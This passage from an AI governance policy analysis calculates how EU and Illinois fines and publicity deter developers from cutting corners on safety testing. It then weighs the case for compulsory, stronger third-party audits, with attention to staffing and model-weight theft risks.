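The Commission can fine a developer at most 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is $0.9 billion for a developer with a turnover of $30 billion. If a violation is worth $0.23 billion to that developer and the maximum fine is all it stands to lose, the deterrence threshold is 0.23/0.9, so the Commission has to detect the violation about 26% of the time to deter it. These figures are illustrative, but a gain of $0.23 billion is not extreme for a company of this size, since it is less than three days' turnover.

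The maximum fine, $0.9 billion, equals about 11 days' turnover. The fine alone cannot deter a violation worth more than that to the developer, even if detection is certain. A violation might be worth that much if, for example, it lets the developer release a model before a competitor and win customers who then stay.

The threshold also rises if the Commission imposes less than the maximum fine, as it might well do for a first violation. A fine of $0.3 billion would require a detection probability of about 77%. Fast growth also raises the threshold, because the cap on fines depends on turnover in the previous financial year. If the developer's sales have since doubled, and the value of the violation has also doubled, to $0.46 billion, the threshold is 51%.

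Losses beyond the fine also lower the threshold. If exposure would cost the developer another $0.3 billion in lost customers and investors' confidence, the total sanction is $1.2 billion and the threshold falls from 26% to 19%. Losing access to the European market could matter more. If withdrawal always followed detection and cost the developer $1.4 billion in profit, the fine and the withdrawal together would lower the threshold to 10%. But regulators may hesitate to take away a product that many businesses use. If only one detected violation in ten led to a withdrawal, the threshold would be 22%.

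The American fines are too small to have much effect on their own. In the earlier example, shortening the risk test saves the developer $10 million, and an Illinois audit that samples five of 20 tests finds the violation with probability 0.2. The developer therefore complies only if discovery would cost it at least $50 million. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. Even if the attorney general treated the shortened test and the false report as separate violations, the fines would total at most $4 million, and the other $46 million would have to come from damage to the developer's reputation, delay and lost business.

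The maximum fine for failing to arrange the first Illinois audit is also $1 million, about what a level 2 audit might cost. A developer that considered only the fine would have little reason to pay for a good audit. But skipping the audit would be hard to hide, because the law requires the developer to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving them.

Publicity is therefore likely to be the main sanction in Illinois, and its effect depends on how much the published report reveals. A report that names the test and the number of missing days could alarm customers, but one that mentions a deviation from internal procedure, with the details blacked out, probably would not. In Europe, the potential fine is large enough to deter many violations, so deterrence there depends much more on whether the Commission can find them.

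### Whether audits should be stronger and compulsory

Much of the case for stronger audits rests on comparisons with other dangerous industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, nuclear power, financial accounts and radio equipment. Government bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where mistakes could seriously harm outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, and where checking a company's claims was expensive or involved sensitive information. Aviation officials design audits, gather the evidence and judge it, while for radio equipment private auditors gather and judge the evidence under government supervision.

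Advanced AI looks more like aviation in these respects. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that need access to a model's internals, and that private firms audit governance and security under public supervision. Their study describes how governments have arranged audits but does not measure which arrangements work best, so it supports this advice only moderately.

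Audits of AI developers are harder to staff than to pay for. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to fall under the Illinois law, and about 0.003% for one with revenue of $30 billion. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees to do the work. Many would need skills that AI developers also want, and a shortage of such people could produce audits that meet the legal requirement but find very little.

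Deeper access also raises the risk of theft, because each additional person who can reach a model's weights is another route for stealing them. A stolen model might do more harm than the violation the auditor was looking for. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises or on secure machines. An internal audit team could also see sensitive records without taking them outside the company, though it would lack an outsider's independence.

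Critics can also argue that it is too early to settle the rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, warns that acting too soon may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. It recommends using the law to gather evidence, and calls for California to strengthen its capacity for independent assessment and make sure that the government is told about serious incidents. Compulsory audits would help with both, provided that regulators could revise the audit standards as they learned.

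The argument for requiring level 2 audits is fairly strong for the largest developers, who can easily afford them and whose carelessness could do the most damage. The argument is weaker at level 3, because a law cannot usefully require an audit that nobody yet knows how to carry out. Meanwhile, governments could pay for trials of level 3 methods, starting with continuous access to test logs, which would make a shortened test much harder to hide.
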